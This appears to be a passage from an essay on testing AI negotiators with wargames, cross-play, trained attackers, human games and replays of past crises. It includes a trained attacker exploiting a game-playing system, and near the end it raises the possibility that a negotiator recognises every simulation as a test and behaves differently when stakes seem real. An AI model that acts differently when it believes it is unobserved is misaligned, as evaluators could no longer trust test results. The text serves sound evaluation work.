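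A model's results also depend on the game and the role it plays. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games against one another, with no self-play. In a game about hidden saboteurs, GPT-5-mini was the best at resisting them but only average as a saboteur. The model that came last overall came first in three games. If a developer tests a negotiator only as the stronger government, the results may not hold when it plays the weaker one.

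Language models may need cross-play less than older self-taught programs do when the aim is cooperation. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning (2026)*, teams of two different models played Hanabi, the card game in which self-taught programs do badly with strangers. In preliminary results from one pair of models, the mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play scores. The models may share conventions because they learned from much the same human writing. If so, the negotiator's success with another company's model is little evidence of how it would handle someone without those conventions.

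Held-out opponents can also show how much a system has adapted to its practice partners. *Beyond Static Evaluation (2026)* compared methods in which language models write and improve strategies for an adversarial game. It tested each strategy against five opponents used in its development and five others. Strategies from one method won more than 70 per cent of games against eight of the ten opponents, while strategies from another won fewer than 30 per cent against many of the unseen ones.

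### When an attacker finds nothing

The strongest test of a claim that a system is hard to beat is to train an attacker against it, as the attack on KataGo demonstrated. A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attacker may have been poorly trained. Melting Pot trained an extra player directly on each test to see how high a score was possible. In 16 of the second version's tests, this player did no better than one moving at random.

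Five of those tests used a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors in which players gather the items before they challenge each other. Agapiou and colleagues then trained a new player with a different learning method, and it achieved strong results. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the bots could not be exploited. Leibo and colleagues think such players can fail because they face strong opponents from the start, while programs in self-play improve together. An evaluator who reports a failed attack should therefore say what the attacker could see, how long it trained and which other methods were tried.

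### People, past cases and predictions

In the first five rounds of Pham and colleagues' race, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, close to the human average of 56 per cent. But in separate statistical models of their choices, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. An opponent trying to provoke or calm the other player would probably get quite different results from a person than from GPT-5.4-nano.

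Giving models personalities is a poor substitute for recruiting people. People's scores on a test of risk appetite, taken before the race, had almost no relation to how they played (the correlation was −0.015). When the researchers described a model's executive as more or less willing to take risks, the share of Unsafe choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points from one end of the scale to the other.

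A badly designed game will also influence the people who play it. If the rules reward attacking, people and models may both attack, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The evaluator should therefore have people play under both sets of rules.

Replaying past cases avoids that problem, because the result comes from history. But a language model's training data probably includes accounts of any famous crisis. If it plays the Soviet Union in 1962 and withdraws its missiles from Cuba, it may only be repeating those accounts. Kesten Green disguised his cases, and Jensen and colleagues had experts rewrite situations from the scholarly literature so that none described a particular event. But a model may still recognize a disguised case that a student would not.

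The evaluator can ask the model afterwards to name the historical case. They can also change a decisive fact, for example by making a blockade impossible, and see whether the model still follows history. Crises from after the model's training are safer to use, but few are suitable. *Learn2Play Bench (2026)* avoids the memory problem completely by using new games with hidden rules. This is a good way to test learning, but an invented game has no history to compare with the result.

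Recording predictions takes little effort. Before the negotiator is tested against another company's model, its developer could write that it will settle at least 80 of 100 disputes and never attack first, then give the dated note to someone outside the team. Pham and colleagues count a result as confirmatory only if they fixed the model, prompts, number of races and rules for excluding data before looking at the results. By that standard, they call their own findings exploratory. Touchent also says he chose his list of moral words after reading the models' reasoning, so the link he found between those words and restraint is a good prediction for someone else to test.

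### Davis's cycle

Simulations and human games can each make up for what the other lacks. Davis (2017), in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, proposes alternating between them. Analysts first put what they know into a model. They then design a human game around what the model is likely to handle badly, such as which options leaders would consider and how they would judge them. After the game, they revise the model and repeat the process.

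Davis, who had directed RAND's work on simulated Soviet leaders, tried this in planning for a crisis on the Korean peninsula. Players in Seoul confirmed much of the initial model, but the game exposed shortcomings, and the analysts added options and considerations it had lacked. This was only one cycle, and Davis planned more.

A later chapter, *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (Davis, 2022), adds runs under many different assumptions about how Red thinks, as RAND had done with its Ivans.

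The negotiator's developer could start with thousands of AI-run games and find that the war rate depends mostly on whether each side can verify the other's withdrawal. People who have worked on real borders could then play one game about verification. If they propose joint patrols, which the simulation didn't offer as an option, the developer adds them and reruns the AI games. The revised simulation will match the human game because the developer changed it to do so, so only another game with new players can test it.

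Davis recommends the cycle when a model already contains a lot of knowledge about the problem, and other approaches when no good model exists or the aim is to find radically new ideas. Problems involving a novel adversary often belong to the second group.

### Publishing the game

Publishing the code, prompts and transcripts lets outsiders run these tests too. Transcripts matter as much as code because a company may withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Agapiou and colleagues add that results in a standard format let researchers combine studies and look for blind spots that no single study would reveal.

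However, later models may be trained on a published test, and its crises would then no longer be unfamiliar to them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the program and most of the crises, and to give the rest to an outside evaluator who releases them when the study is over.

### Which tests to pay for

Few developers could run every test for every claim, and they don't need to. The audit of the rules and the recorded prediction should come first, since they take perhaps a few days and the other results are hard to interpret without them.

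Changing the rules is the next most valuable test. In the invented example, the evaluator would have learned more from a handful of games under the second rules than from another thousand under the first. A developer who can run 560 games of one negotiator should divide them among several designs. They could play 140 in each combination of two rule sets and two opponents, with one opponent built by another company, which would add cross-play for little extra work.

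A trained attacker comes fourth for most claims, but second if the developer says the system is hard to beat or a real opponent would have a strong reason to try to beat it. When training an attacker is too expensive, it is reasonable to start with a skilled person who has the game's records and is told to do damage.

Human games come fifth because they can be very expensive. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, puts the cost of a typical analytic wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A developer should save such a game for the assumption that cheaper tests have shown to matter most. Having students play the negotiator's own text game would cost far less, so it could come earlier.

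Replays of past cases come last, even though they are easy to run, because the model may succeed only by remembering what happened. A failure is more informative, because a simulation that can't reproduce a crisis the model has read about is unlikely to do better with one that nobody has seen.

### What every version leaves out

Rubel judges a game's validity by how useful its results are in the future conflict where someone applies them. The same border game could therefore be valid for one border and misleading for another. The developer cannot find out which border the negotiator will face by rerunning the game.

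Tests inside the simulation also can't detect anything that every version of it leaves out. For example, if every version of rock-paper-scissors leaves out dynamite, no test will show how dynamite would change the game. Melting Pot is designed to change only the players and keep its game worlds the same, so it can't show that a world is wrong.

If the negotiator recognises every version as a test, these tests also cannot show how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real. The developer could use the simulations to predict how the negotiator will behave in low-stakes commercial negotiations, then compare the prediction with what it does, although such negotiations would still be quite different from a border crisis.

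Suppose a militia that answers to neither government controls the only bridge across the real border. If nobody who built or played the game knew about the militia, the negotiator could pass all six tests and still sign a withdrawal agreement that the militia would break.
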